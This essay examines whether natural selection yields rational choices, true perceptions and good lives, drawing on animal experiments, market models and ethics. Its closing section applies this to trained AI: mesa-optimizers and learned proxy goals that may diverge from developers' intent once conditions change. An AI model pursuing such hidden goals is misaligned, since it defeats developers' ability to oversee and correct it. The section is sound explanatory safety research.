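Choosing an option as often as it succeeds is called *probability matching*, and people do it in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, the subject repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on. One comes on 75 per cent of the time, at random. Someone who always guesses that light is right 75 per cent of the time, but many people guess it only about three times in four. They are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent of the time.

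The guesser is irrational by the usual standard, since she wants to be right and could easily be right more often. An animal in the model is irrational in the same sense if its goal is to maximize its expected number of offspring, because matching gives it 1.88 expected offspring and always choosing A would give it 2.25.

The matching animal does better if we measure its success by its share of the next generation. If the whole population already matches, it multiplies by 2.25 in a sunny year, so an A-chooser's three offspring are 1.33 times the average. Three years in four are sunny, so an A-chooser's expected share, relative to the average, is 1. In a rainy year the population multiplies by only 0.75, so a B-chooser's three offspring are 4 times the average. One year in four is rainy, so a B-chooser's expected share is also 1. No animal could raise its expected share by switching, which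 agrees with Brennan and Lo's general condition for the best mixture. They call matching a primitive version of altruism because the individual seems to give something up for the population, but it gives up nothing if its goal is to maximize its expected share.

None of this makes the person in the laboratory rational. Her wrong guesses don't end her family line, and they have no connection with her relatives' guesses. At most, the model could explain how she came to have a habit that doesn't suit the task. Brennan and Lo think the habit is ancient and cite reports of it in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

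The evidence on whether selection produces rational decision-makers is mixed. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, note that many species stay with the better option, while humans tend to match, choosing each option about as often as it is correct. They evolved simulated animals that had to predict repeating sequences. Animals with little memory could not learn the longer sequences and evolved to always choose the more common symbol. Those with more memory learned the sequences, but when given a sequence with no pattern, they matched and did worse than the simpler animals. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses a similar explanation for people, who may be looking for a pattern that isn't there. It supports this with the finding that people who match when there is no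 pattern do better than others when there is one.

The pattern-search explanation fits the laboratory results better, because a guesser who suspects a pattern has a reason to vary her guesses. Brennan and Lo's model is more convincing for organisms that share their risks, such as desert plants. Some reports of matching in animals may concern Herrnstein's matching law rather than probability matching. Brennan and Lo treat these as two names for the same thing, but *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* warns against confusing them. Under the matching law, an animal gets the same average return from every option it uses regularly, so an animal that always chose the better light would satisfy it.

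### Choices that go round in a circle

Economists also expect a rational agent to be consistent. Its preferences should form a single order (*transitivity*), and adding a third option should not change which of the first two it prefers. Researchers have seen honeybees, grey jays and hummingbirds violate the second rule, according to Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014).

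McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal can break both rules while getting food at the highest possible rate. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, they assume that the foods available now are a clue to what will be available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

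This can produce circular preferences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Food A gives 4 units of energy and takes one minute to eat, B gives 7 and takes two minutes, and C gives 12 and takes four. Time spent eating is time not spent finding other food, so an animal should subtract the value of the lost minutes from the energy each food gives. That value depends on what other food is likely to be around. Suppose a minute is worth 3.2 units when A and B are in sight, 2.6 when B and C are, and 2.5 when A and C are.

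| Foods in sight | Value of a minute | Net gain from each | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.2 | A: 0.8, B: 0.6 | A |
| B and C | 2.6 | B: 1.8, C: 1.6 | B |
| A and C | 2.5 | A: 1.5, C: 2.0 | C |

The animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and it is right each time.

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that there was nothing anomalous about this, because there are really more than three options. "A when B is also around" is a different option from "A when C is also around". The same kind of redescription could make selection among the side-blotched lizards look consistent, but here it leads to a prediction, because the value of a minute is a fact about the animal's surroundings that we can measure separately from its choices. The circles should disappear if the foods are certain to remain available, since *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected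 Value* notes that the model produces violations only when options may not be there later. Nature News reports that the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty suggested training animals on foods with different chances of disappearing, which would be a fair test of this prediction.

Animals in a laboratory may also be using rules that work well outside it. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may do equally well in the environment where they evolved but very differently in a new one. A wild animal usually meets foods one at a time and has to decide whether to eat or keep looking, so an experimenter who offers two foods together poses an unusual problem.

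Some inconsistency is probably a side effect of how a nervous system works. In one experiment in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one odour to another by about two to one, but the preference reversed, by about the same ratio, when researchers added a third odour that attracted only about a tenth of the worms. The paper traces such effects to interactions inside single sensory neurons, and a worm with so few neurons may have no easy way to keep the signals apart. By contrast, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked females from different genetic lines in a consistent order and had more offspring as a result of their choices. Selection can produce consistent choosers when consistency increases reproductive success, but an inconsistent choice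 does not by itself show that an animal has chosen badly.

### True beliefs and useful ones

Good choices usually depend on true beliefs. An animal that misjudges where a cliff ends will probably leave few descendants. Dennett argued similarly in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we can predict what animals and people will do by assuming that they mostly believe what they should, given their needs and experience, and that selection explains why this assumption is usually safe.

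The philosopher Stephen Stich rejected the argument in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He objects that selection does not always produce the best available design. More interestingly, he argues that even a perfect design might not favour true beliefs, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoid it from then on, even if an experimenter made them ill with radiation. They wrongly treat a harmless food as poisonous, but they lose only a few meals by doing so, while eating a poisonous food could kill them.

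Suppose 5 of every 100 berries are poisonous. Eating a good berry earns 1 point, and eating a poisonous one loses 100. Out of 100 berries, a careful observer eats 1 poisonous berry and rejects 2 good ones, while a timid observer rejects all 5 poisonous berries and 38 good ones.

| | Wrong judgements | Good berries eaten | Poisonous berries eaten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful observer | 3 | 93 | 1 | −7 |
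| Timid observer | 38 | 57 | 0 | +57 |

Selection would favour the timid observer, who is wrong almost thirteen times as often.

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Dennett reply that a cautious action need not come from a false belief. A person may refuse a strange mushroom while correctly believing that it is probably safe, because "probably" isn't good enough. An animal that can represent both how likely something is and how much it matters does not need false beliefs to act cautiously. After reviewing many proposed cases of useful false belief, McKay and Dennett accept only people's inflated views of themselves and those close to them as a good candidate.

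This reply is convincing for creatures that can judge how likely something is separately from how much it matters. Stich's point still applies to those that cannot, and it is not clear that the rat has a belief as specific as that the food is probably safe. Selection favours true beliefs when one belief has to guide many different actions. When a judgement guides only one action, such as accepting or rejecting a berry, selection affects it only through the consequences of that action.

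### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has extended this sort of argument from belief to perception. He holds that evolution has hidden reality from us, much as icons on a computer screen hide the circuits behind them. In *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (2010), he, Justin Mark and Brian Marion simulated creatures with different ways of seeing, which competed by choosing among territories with different amounts of a resource. Some saw the amounts in their true order, while others saw only how good each territory was for them. In many simulations, the creatures that saw the true order died out.

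A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose a territory's water level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a creature survives only between 25 and 75, because less means drought and more means flood. Two creatures each choose between two territories, and each can distinguish only two categories of water level. The truthful one sees "low" (below 50) and "high" (above 50). Half of the territories in each category are deadly, so seeing the category doesn't help it choose, and it survives half the time. The other sees "middling" (25 to 75) and "extreme" (anything else). It survives whenever at least one territory is middling, which is 75 per cent of the time.

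Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) later proved a general version in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They assumed that every way of assigning payoffs to states of the world is equally likely. The fitness strategy then beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where *n* is the number of different perceptions a creature can have. With 101 perceptions, the probability is at least 98 per cent.

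The theorem depends heavily on how it defines the two strategies. The truthful creature acts as if the most likely state of the world were certain, while its rival weights the payoff in each possible state by that state's probability. A perceiver that kept track of its uncertainty would not have this disadvantage. The rival also needs information about the real world for its calculation, so its success hardly shows that evolution hides reality. And if every possible pattern of payoffs were equally likely, knowing the value of 50 litres of water would be no more help in predicting the value of 51 litres than the value of 5. Most needs of most animals are not like that.

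Other critics have changed the simulations. The creature that sees only "middling" and "extreme" cannot tell a drought from a flood. This doesn't matter while it has one need, but it would if it sometimes wanted a dry place to sleep and sometimes deep water to fish in. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) evolved simulated creatures with fixed perceptions and changing goals, and found that selection favored accurate perception as the number of goals grew. Manolo Martínez (2019) reached a similar conclusion by constructing counterexamples to Hoffman's theory.

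Some philosophers also object that the argument defeats itself, because it relies on evolutionary biology, which people learned about through the perceptions that the argument gives them reason to distrust. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract mathematics of selection. That may rescue the theorem, but he still needs a reason to think it describes us. The simulations do support the more modest conclusion that a creature with limited perception will evolve to notice the differences that matter to it and miss others.

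### Do markets select the rational?

Economists ask a similar question about firms and investors, because competition removes them as well as animals. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that economists could explain much of business behaviour without assuming that anybody maximises profit. Under uncertainty, he thought, a firm can't use profit maximisation as a guide, since each choice leads to a range of possible profits. Competition acts on the profits firms actually make, so profitable firms survive and others imitate them, whether they succeeded through skill or luck.

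Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving after a day, although none of them planned anything. If someone moves the stations to a different road, the economist can predict that travellers will still be driving on that road instead.

Alchian's argument explains why surviving firms suit their conditions, but it does not show that they are rational. A firm can survive on a profit far below the maximum, and competition can select only among practices that firms have tried. Selection also requires firms to keep doing whatever made them successful, because a firm that succeeds by chance and then changes its methods does not pass on the ones it succeeded with.

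Financial markets are easier to analyse, because an investor's gains directly increase the money she has to invest next. Suppose that 75 per cent of years are good, and that investors can buy claims that pay out only in good years or only in bad years. Each of two investors splits all her money between the two kinds of claim, the first putting a share q₁ into good-year claims and the second a share q₂. Both pay the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's. That ratio is multiplied by q₁/q₂ in a good year and by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂) in a bad one.

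This is the same calculation as for the nesting animals. An investor who divides her money 75 to 25 will eventually overtake anyone who uses a different fixed division. Someone who divides it 60 to 40, because she thinks only 60 per cent of years are good, falls behind by about 5 per cent a year. After a century with 75 good years, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's has grown about 146-fold.

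However, investors need more than accurate forecasts to survive. An investor who knows the exact odds but maximizes expected wealth will put everything into good-year claims whenever they are cheap enough, and lose it all in the first bad year. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that, when everyone saves at the same rate, an investor with correct beliefs can lose out to one with wrong beliefs whose investments happen to be closer to the best division.

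Alvaro Sandroni found more favourable conditions in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). His investors also decide how much to save, plan for the whole future, and will do almost anything to avoid being left with nothing. The market is *complete*, so they can trade claims on every possible event. Among equally patient investors, those who forecast accurately survive and drive out those who persistently don't. Attitudes to risk no longer decide the outcome. An investor buys little protection against futures she thinks unlikely, so if her forecasts are poor, she tends to have little in the futures that actually occur.

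Blume and Easley (2006) generalised this in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*. In a complete market where total wealth stays within fixed limits, each investor has a survival index:

log(patience) − (average error of her forecasts)

Patience is how much she values next year compared with this year, and the error is the distance between her believed odds and the actual odds, measured in the same way as the 5 per cent above. Only investors with the highest index survive. An investor can survive with incorrect forecasts if they are less wrong than everyone else's.

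A patient investor can therefore survive with worse forecasts. In the simplest version of the model, an investor's patience equals the share of her wealth she keeps invested each year. If the accurate investor keeps 90 per cent invested and the one who forecasts 60 per cent keeps 98 per cent invested, the less accurate investor gains on the other by about 3.5 per cent a year.

Selection can also fail to favor accurate investors when the market is incomplete. Suppose investors can hold only one asset and have no way to bet against each other's forecasts. Someone who overestimates what the asset will earn may therefore save more and gradually come to own most of it. Her mistake makes her richer, but it also makes her consume less than she would have chosen had she known the truth.

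Even where selection favours accuracy, it can be very slow. An investor who thinks that 70 per cent of years are good, when the true figure is 75, falls behind an equally patient rival who believes the correct figure by about 0.6 per cent a year. At that rate, her wealth takes about 112 years to halve relative to her rival's.

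## Whether selection makes things better for those it acts on

Selection can favour an overoptimistic investor without making her better off by her own standard. Many people have nevertheless believed that, in the long run, whatever selection favours is good. The best known is the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864.

### Spencer's optimism

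Spencer wrote in *Social Statics* (1851), eight years before Darwin published his theory, that progress is "not an accident, but a necessity". He gave his best argument for this in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). A species whose members enjoyed eating poison would die out, so surviving species mostly enjoy what is good for them and dislike what harms them. Spencer thought social life shapes character in a similar way. War rewards aggression, but trade rewards people who keep agreements, so as trade replaced war, people would come to enjoy helping each other as naturally as they enjoy food.

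Spencer's argument relied partly on the mistaken belief that children biologically inherit habits their parents have acquired. But customs do pass from parents to children, so a defender could restate the argument in terms of culture.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, describes morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. For example, two hunters have good and bad days by chance. Extra meat is worth little to the one who has plenty and may save the life of the one who has none, so hunters who share survive bad days that kill hunters who don't. Wealth further reduces what a person loses by sharing, so Vallstrom predicts that cooperation will grow as societies become richer. He expects the same pressure to act on artificial intelligence.

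His evidence includes experiments in which people gave away a smaller share of large sums than of small ones, and lied more readily for large rewards. He infers that wealth should make people more generous and honest, since a given sum matters less to a rich person. That may be true of small sums, but rich societies also have larger prizes to compete for.

### Huxley's garden and Moore's question

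T. H. Huxley, who had defended Darwin's theory for thirty years, attacked this kind of optimism in an 1893 lecture at Oxford, *Evolution and Ethics*. He pointed out that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants would be lichens and microscopic algae. He also observed that our cruel impulses evolved just as our kind ones did, so evolution may explain why we have both but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

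Huxley compared society to a garden. Wild plants would soon take over an untended plot, so the gardener pulls them up and gives the plants he values the conditions they need. Ethical conduct similarly aims to make as many people as possible fit to survive, whereas the struggle for existence would leave only the fittest. *The Wonder of Evolution* quotes his conclusion that moral progress depends "not on imitating the cosmic process, still less in running away from it", but on combating it.

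The obvious objection is that evolution produced the gardener too. Huxley accepted this in an introduction he added in 1894, and the philosopher John Dewey pressed the point a few years later, arguing that a gardener always uses some natural forces against others rather than fighting nature as a whole. Dewey was right, but that doesn't make Spencer right, because the gardener still has to decide which plants to keep, and he can't do that by finding out which would win without him.

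The philosopher G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But we can sensibly ask whether such conduct is good, so the two expressions cannot mean the same thing.

Moore's test has a weakness, because two expressions with different meanings can refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. But chemists had to show that it was, and an optimist about evolution would have to do something similar. Moore allowed for a reading of Spencer on which evolution is a sign of goodness rather than its definition, because more evolved conduct brings more pleasure. This version is much harder to refute by argument alone, because it makes the factual claim that selection tends to produce results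 that are good by some independent standard. Biologists have tested cases that bear on this claim.

### A chromosome that can destroy its population

Survival is about the least demanding standard. Hamilton (1967) showed with a simple model in *Extraordinary sex ratios* that selection among genes can fail to meet even that standard.

The paper starts from Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female, so parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. This reasoning applies to genes that pass through both sexes, but a Y chromosome passes only from father to son.

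If sperm carrying a mutant Y chromosome always reached the egg first, a male with that chromosome would have only sons. He would pass his Y to all of his offspring, whereas an ordinary male passes his to only half. The ratio of mutant to ordinary males would therefore double each generation, however many males there already were. The table starts with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, one of them a mutant, and assumes that each female mates once, at random, and has two offspring who survive.

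| Generation | Males with the mutant Y | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 970 |
| 10 | 51% | 412 |
| 12 | 80% | 67 |
| 14 | 94% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.08 |

The fractions are expected numbers. In *Return to equilibrium*, a summary of Hamilton's paper, Collins also gives fifteen generations for the expected number of females to fall below one. Collins adds that a mutant X chromosome could make a population all female, though more slowly. The mutant Y has twice the fitness of its rival in every generation until there are no females left.

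The review *Sex chromosome meiotic drive* (2001) reports that real chromosomes distort sex ratios in plants, mammals and flies. These chromosomes can lower a population's mean fitness and may drive a species extinct. Many species with a distorting X, however, have evolved genes on the Y and other chromosomes that suppress it. This follows from Fisher's argument that when one sex becomes scarce, any gene on an ordinary chromosome that restores it has an advantage.

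But a suppressor has to arise within fifteen generations, which is not long. If none does, the distorter may still disappear along with the population that carries it. Discover describes Hamilton's case of a species divided into groups with little movement between them, in which a distorter destroys one group and migrants from another later resettle the area. Biologists may underestimate how often such chromosomes arise because they can only study populations that have survived.

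### Bacteria that cheat

Cheating can drive a population of bacteria extinct, as the mutant Y does in Hamilton's model. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into hardy spores, and many of the others die. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains that some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells.

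Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheater leaves three times as many spores as a cooperator in the same mound, and that the mound's total output is proportional to the share of cooperators in it. If cheaters start at 10 per cent of the mound, they reach 25 per cent after one cycle of starvation and regrowth, 50 after two, 75 after three and 90 after four. By then the mound produces a ninth as many spores as it did at the start.

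Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheaters with ordinary cells and took them through several such cycles. The outcome depended on the strain of cheater. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency without doing much damage, while others persisted only after the whole population had crashed. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the ordinary cells survived, and in others everything died. The experiment shows that selection within a population can destroy it, but not that cheating usually leads to extinction.

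Selection can also repair the damage. Fiegna and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that a single mutation had turned a descendant of such cheaters into a strain that formed spores without help. It outcompeted both the cheaters and the original cooperators, and the cheaters could no longer exploit it. But the population could have died out before the mutation arose.

### Beetles and hens

Selection between groups might correct the harm that selection within groups can do. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that groups of animals which limited their own breeding would avoid starvation and outlast groups that did not. Wade tested selection on whole groups of flour beetles in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976). He started each treatment with 48 groups of 16 adults and counted the adults in each group after 37 days. In one treatment he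 founded the next 48 groups from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment each group founded one successor, so selection acted only within groups.

*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the groups Wade had selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those he had selected for small size averaged 20. The control groups fell from over 200 adults to about 50. Individual selection was therefore shrinking the populations, presumably because a beetle that eats other beetles' eggs feeds itself at the group's expense. Wade's selection for large groups mostly prevented a decline.

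Yudkowsky says in his essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that adults in the small groups ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Cannibalism was probably only part of the reason the groups were small, since Wade's own summary lists it as one of several traits that changed, along with fertility and speed of development. Still, selecting for small groups did not lead the beetles to spare the young, because eating them is an effective way to keep a group small.

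Group selection made life better for some hens. Laying hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and selected or rejected the whole family.

| Per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
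|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. If the hens had lived longer but laid at their old rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each, so roughly three fifths of the extra eggs came from longer survival. By the sixth generation they died at about the same rate as unselected hens living alone, and Muir concluded that beak-trimming might no longer be necessary.

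The unselected hens lived in single cages, so this comparison can't rule out that generation 2 had a bad year. A second comparison makes a bad year unlikely to be the whole explanation. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) report in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that survival got worse when breeders started from the same stock and selected the best individual hens. A hen can lay well because she bullies her neighbours, and breeding from the best layers then produces cages of hens that bully each other.

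### When selection favours cooperation

Muir controlled which hens lived together and which families bred. Cooperation can also spread without a breeder, even if cooperators have fewer offspring than selfish individuals in every group. Suppose each selfish animal's number of offspring is 1.2 plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, and each cooperator in that group has 0.2 fewer. Two groups of 100 animals have different shares of cooperators.

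| Cooperators | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring | 208 of 264 (79%) | 28 of 156 (18%) | 236 of 420 (56%) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. If the groups never mixed, selfish animals would eventually take over both. For cooperation to keep spreading, the animals must regularly form new groups in which cooperators are again mostly with other cooperators. Biologists call this *assortment*. If the new groups were large and formed at random, each would have nearly the same mix, and cooperators would lose.

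Kinship is the commonest source of assortment, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness, all measured through effects on offspring. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own so that her sister can raise three more. The rule gives 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the behaviour spreads. We can check this by following a rare gene for helping. The bird's own chick would have carried it with probability 1/2, and each niece or nephew carries it with probability 1/4. She therefore loses half a copy on average and gains three quarters. If the sister were only a half-sister, the gain would be three eighths of a copy, and the behaviour would not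 spread.

In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues tested the effect of kinship directly. They selected for weight at 43 days in birds that lived 16 to a cage, counting dead birds as weighing nothing. Some cages held families, and others held mixed groups in which no two birds had the same father. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the families and by 0.13 grams in the mixed groups. In the families 6.6 per cent of birds died, compared with 8.5 per cent in the mixed groups.

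High relatedness does not prevent conflict. Miles notes in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that naked mole-rats in the same colony have an average relatedness of 0.81, yet the queen usually attacks and kills females who challenge her for the right to breed. Hamilton's rule allows for this. If killing a rival means the rival has ten fewer offspring and the queen has nine more, the queen gains 9 and loses only 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

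Unrelated animals can cooperate through *reciprocity*, which Robert Trivers proposed in 1971. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation scored 3 each, mutual defection 1 and defecting against a cooperator 5, defectors took over a population whose members met at random and only once. If each pair instead plays ten rounds, two players who cooperate first and then copy each other's last move, a strategy called *tit for tat*, get 30 each. A defector playing against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total, so tit for tat is stable once it is common. A single tit for tat player among defectors gets 9 points to their 10. In this example, the strategy therefore spreads only once it makes up about 6 per cent of the population, or less if its players tend to meet each other.

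*Policing* can maintain cooperation by removing the benefit of selfishness. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. The queen mates with many drones, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. If ten drones have fathered equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15, while her relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Workers that eat each other's eggs therefore help the queen's sons, who are closer relatives. Policing has also evolved in *Myxococcus*. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment by Manhes and Velicer in which cooperators that lived with cheaters for a long time evolved the ability to suppress them, though nobody knows how they do it.

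Miles argues that natural selection normally produces "a world without compassion", a phrase he takes from the primatologist Frans de Waal, and that humans are the one exception among more than a billion species. He concludes that an artificial mind developed by similar means would be a billion times more likely to lack compassion than to have it. But species are not independent trials, and we can't use their number to estimate the odds for something people train on purpose. De Waal also described chimpanzees comforting the victims of attacks, which suggests that compassion is less rare than Miles claims.

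However, these routes to cooperation protect only relatives, partners in repeated dealings, and members of groups that can punish. Cooperation within a group can also make outsiders worse off, as elk are when the wolves hunting them cooperate well.

### Fitness and suffering

A population can flourish, and its members can cooperate, while most of them have bad lives. The main reason to expect better lives is Spencer's argument that pain tracks harm, but selection should match the two only loosely. When missing a real danger does much more harm than a false alarm, selection favours frequent false alarms, as it favoured the timid observer who rejected good berries. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. If the alarm is a bout of panic or nausea, the animal suffers each time, even when it is in no danger.

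The economist Yew-Kwang Ng went further in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), arguing that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. Most animals have far more offspring than can survive, so there are many failures for every success. Ng assumed that enjoyment rewards success and suffering penalises failure, that an animal's motivation depends on the gap between the two, and that intense feelings use up energy. Selection should therefore produce the required gap using as little energy as possible. He concluded that if each extra degree of feeling uses more energy than the last, and enjoyment uses as much energy as equally intense suffering, total suffering will exceed total enjoyment.

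Nearly a quarter of a century later, Ng and Zach Groff found an error in this model. In *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019), they showed that the conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions. A simple version of the model makes the reason clear. Let E be the enjoyment of each animal that succeeds and S the suffering of each one that fails, with *n* failures for every success. If a feeling of intensity *x* costs x^k, selection minimises

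E^k + nS^k

while keeping E + S fixed. The cheapest combination has

E/S = n^(1/(k − 1))

Failure is common, so it takes fewer resources to make each failure hurt a little and each success feel very good. Whether the stronger enjoyment of the few that succeed makes up for the suffering of the many that fail depends on how steeply the resources needed rise with the intensity of the feeling. The table assumes 100 failures for every success.

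| Cost of a feeling | Enjoyment per success, if suffering per failure is 1 | Total enjoyment : total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 10,000 | 100 : 1 |
| x² | 100 | 1 : 1 |
| x³ | 10 | 1 : 10 |

All three curves meet the condition that each extra degree of feeling requires more resources than the last. Nobody has measured the real curve, or knows whether it is the same for pleasure and pain. Groff and Ng concluded that the corrected model does not settle whether suffering outweighs pleasure. They also found that a higher rate of failure can raise or lower average welfare, and that suffering may outweigh pleasure in animals with more intense experiences.

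*Positive Wild Animal Welfare* quotes Johannsen's version of a simpler argument that does not rely on the model: most sentient animals belong to species that have many young, most of those young suffer and die soon after birth, and so most sentient animals do not have good lives. The paper argues that these short lives need not contain much suffering, and that where they do, the survivors' good lives can outweigh it.

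This reply is more convincing for birds that lose a few chicks than for fish that lay millions of eggs. If a million larvae die for each adult that survives, and each larva suffers for one minute, the total is nearly two years of suffering per survivor, which is a lot for one fish's pleasures to outweigh. If the larvae feel nothing, the total is zero. The dispute depends mostly on which young animals are sentient, and at what age, and we cannot determine that from evolutionary theory alone.

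### Good by whose standard

Muir's hens and modern meat chickens show that the effect of selection on animals depends on how far their interests coincide with the farmer's. Muir selected on survival and egg production over a whole year. A dead or badly injured hen lays few eggs, so the farmer's interest and the hen's largely coincided. Breeders of meat chickens selected mainly for fast growth, and farmers slaughter the birds at about six weeks, so a bird with weak legs could still be profitable. Toby Knowles and colleagues reported in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008) that more than a quarter of the birds in the British flocks they examined walked badly at around 40 days old, and about 3 per cent could hardly walk.

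Selection is good for those it acts on when their welfare contributes to whatever is being selected, and when those who harm others bear enough of the consequences. Sisters sharing cages met both conditions fairly well, but a mutant Y chromosome meets neither, because it multiplies fastest by removing the females it needs to persist.

Even the hens' success depends on the standard used to judge it. Muir reasonably took better survival as evidence of better well-being, because being pecked to death is a very bad way to die. But van Rooijen (2014), in *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being*, points out that healthy animals can still suffer if they are kept in conditions too different from those their wild ancestors were adapted to. A hen that lives for 348 days in a cage may still want to scratch in the earth and build a nest, and her survival and egg count would not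 show this. A breeder who cared about this would have to find out what the hens want and select hens or build cages accordingly.

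## What human evolution suggests about trained AI systems

A poultry breeder can count a hen's eggs without finding out what she wants. Developers who train AI systems are in a similar position, because they can score what a system does but can't easily check what it is aiming at. Several writers on AI safety have argued from human evolution that the two may well differ. The argument goes like this:

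1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how many descendants they left.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as food, sex, friendship and status, which used to lead to descendants.
3. When conditions changed, these wants came apart from reproduction, and people mostly followed their wants.
4. Training also shapes a system from outside, by rewarding what it does.
5. A trained AI system may therefore want something other than what its developers trained it for, and they may not discover this until conditions change.

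In this sense, a system "wants" an outcome if it acts to bring that outcome about in a range of circumstances, whether or not it feels anything.

### From condoms to neural networks

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that natural selection had a single criterion, genetic fitness, but produced people with "a thousand shards of desire", who use condoms and eat chocolate without feeling that they have missed the point. Yudkowsky was glad of this, since he did not want our descendants to fill the galaxies with efficient replicators. A similar result would be worse for us if we trained AI systems toward one goal and they came to want other things.

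*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a general account of how this could happen in machine learning. To train a neural network, programmers choose an objective, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores well. The usual algorithm, *gradient descent*, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it. This is a search through possible networks. The network it finds may itself carry out searches, evaluating possible actions and selecting those that do best by some objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below". The programmers choose the training objective, but nobody directly chooses the network's own objective,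 because training keeps whatever led to good scores.

Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will behave identically during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will go to a red object, which is the wrong target, as skilfully as the first goes to a door.

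Hubinger and colleagues also give a rough model of when training would produce a searching network at all. Let P be the total amount of search that training does, measured in bits, and N the number of situations that each need a different response. Let *x* be the amount of search the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the part of P it takes to build a network that can do this. The total search behind each response is then

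(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a network that can do 20 bits of search takes 200 of them. With two situations, ready-made responses get 500 bits each, while a searching network gets 420 per situation. With a hundred situations, ready-made responses get only 10 bits each, while a searching network gets 28. Searching is better once the number of situations, N, exceeds f(x)/x, which is 10 here. The model is crude, since real situations have much in common, but it suggests why plants can manage with fixed responses and people could not.

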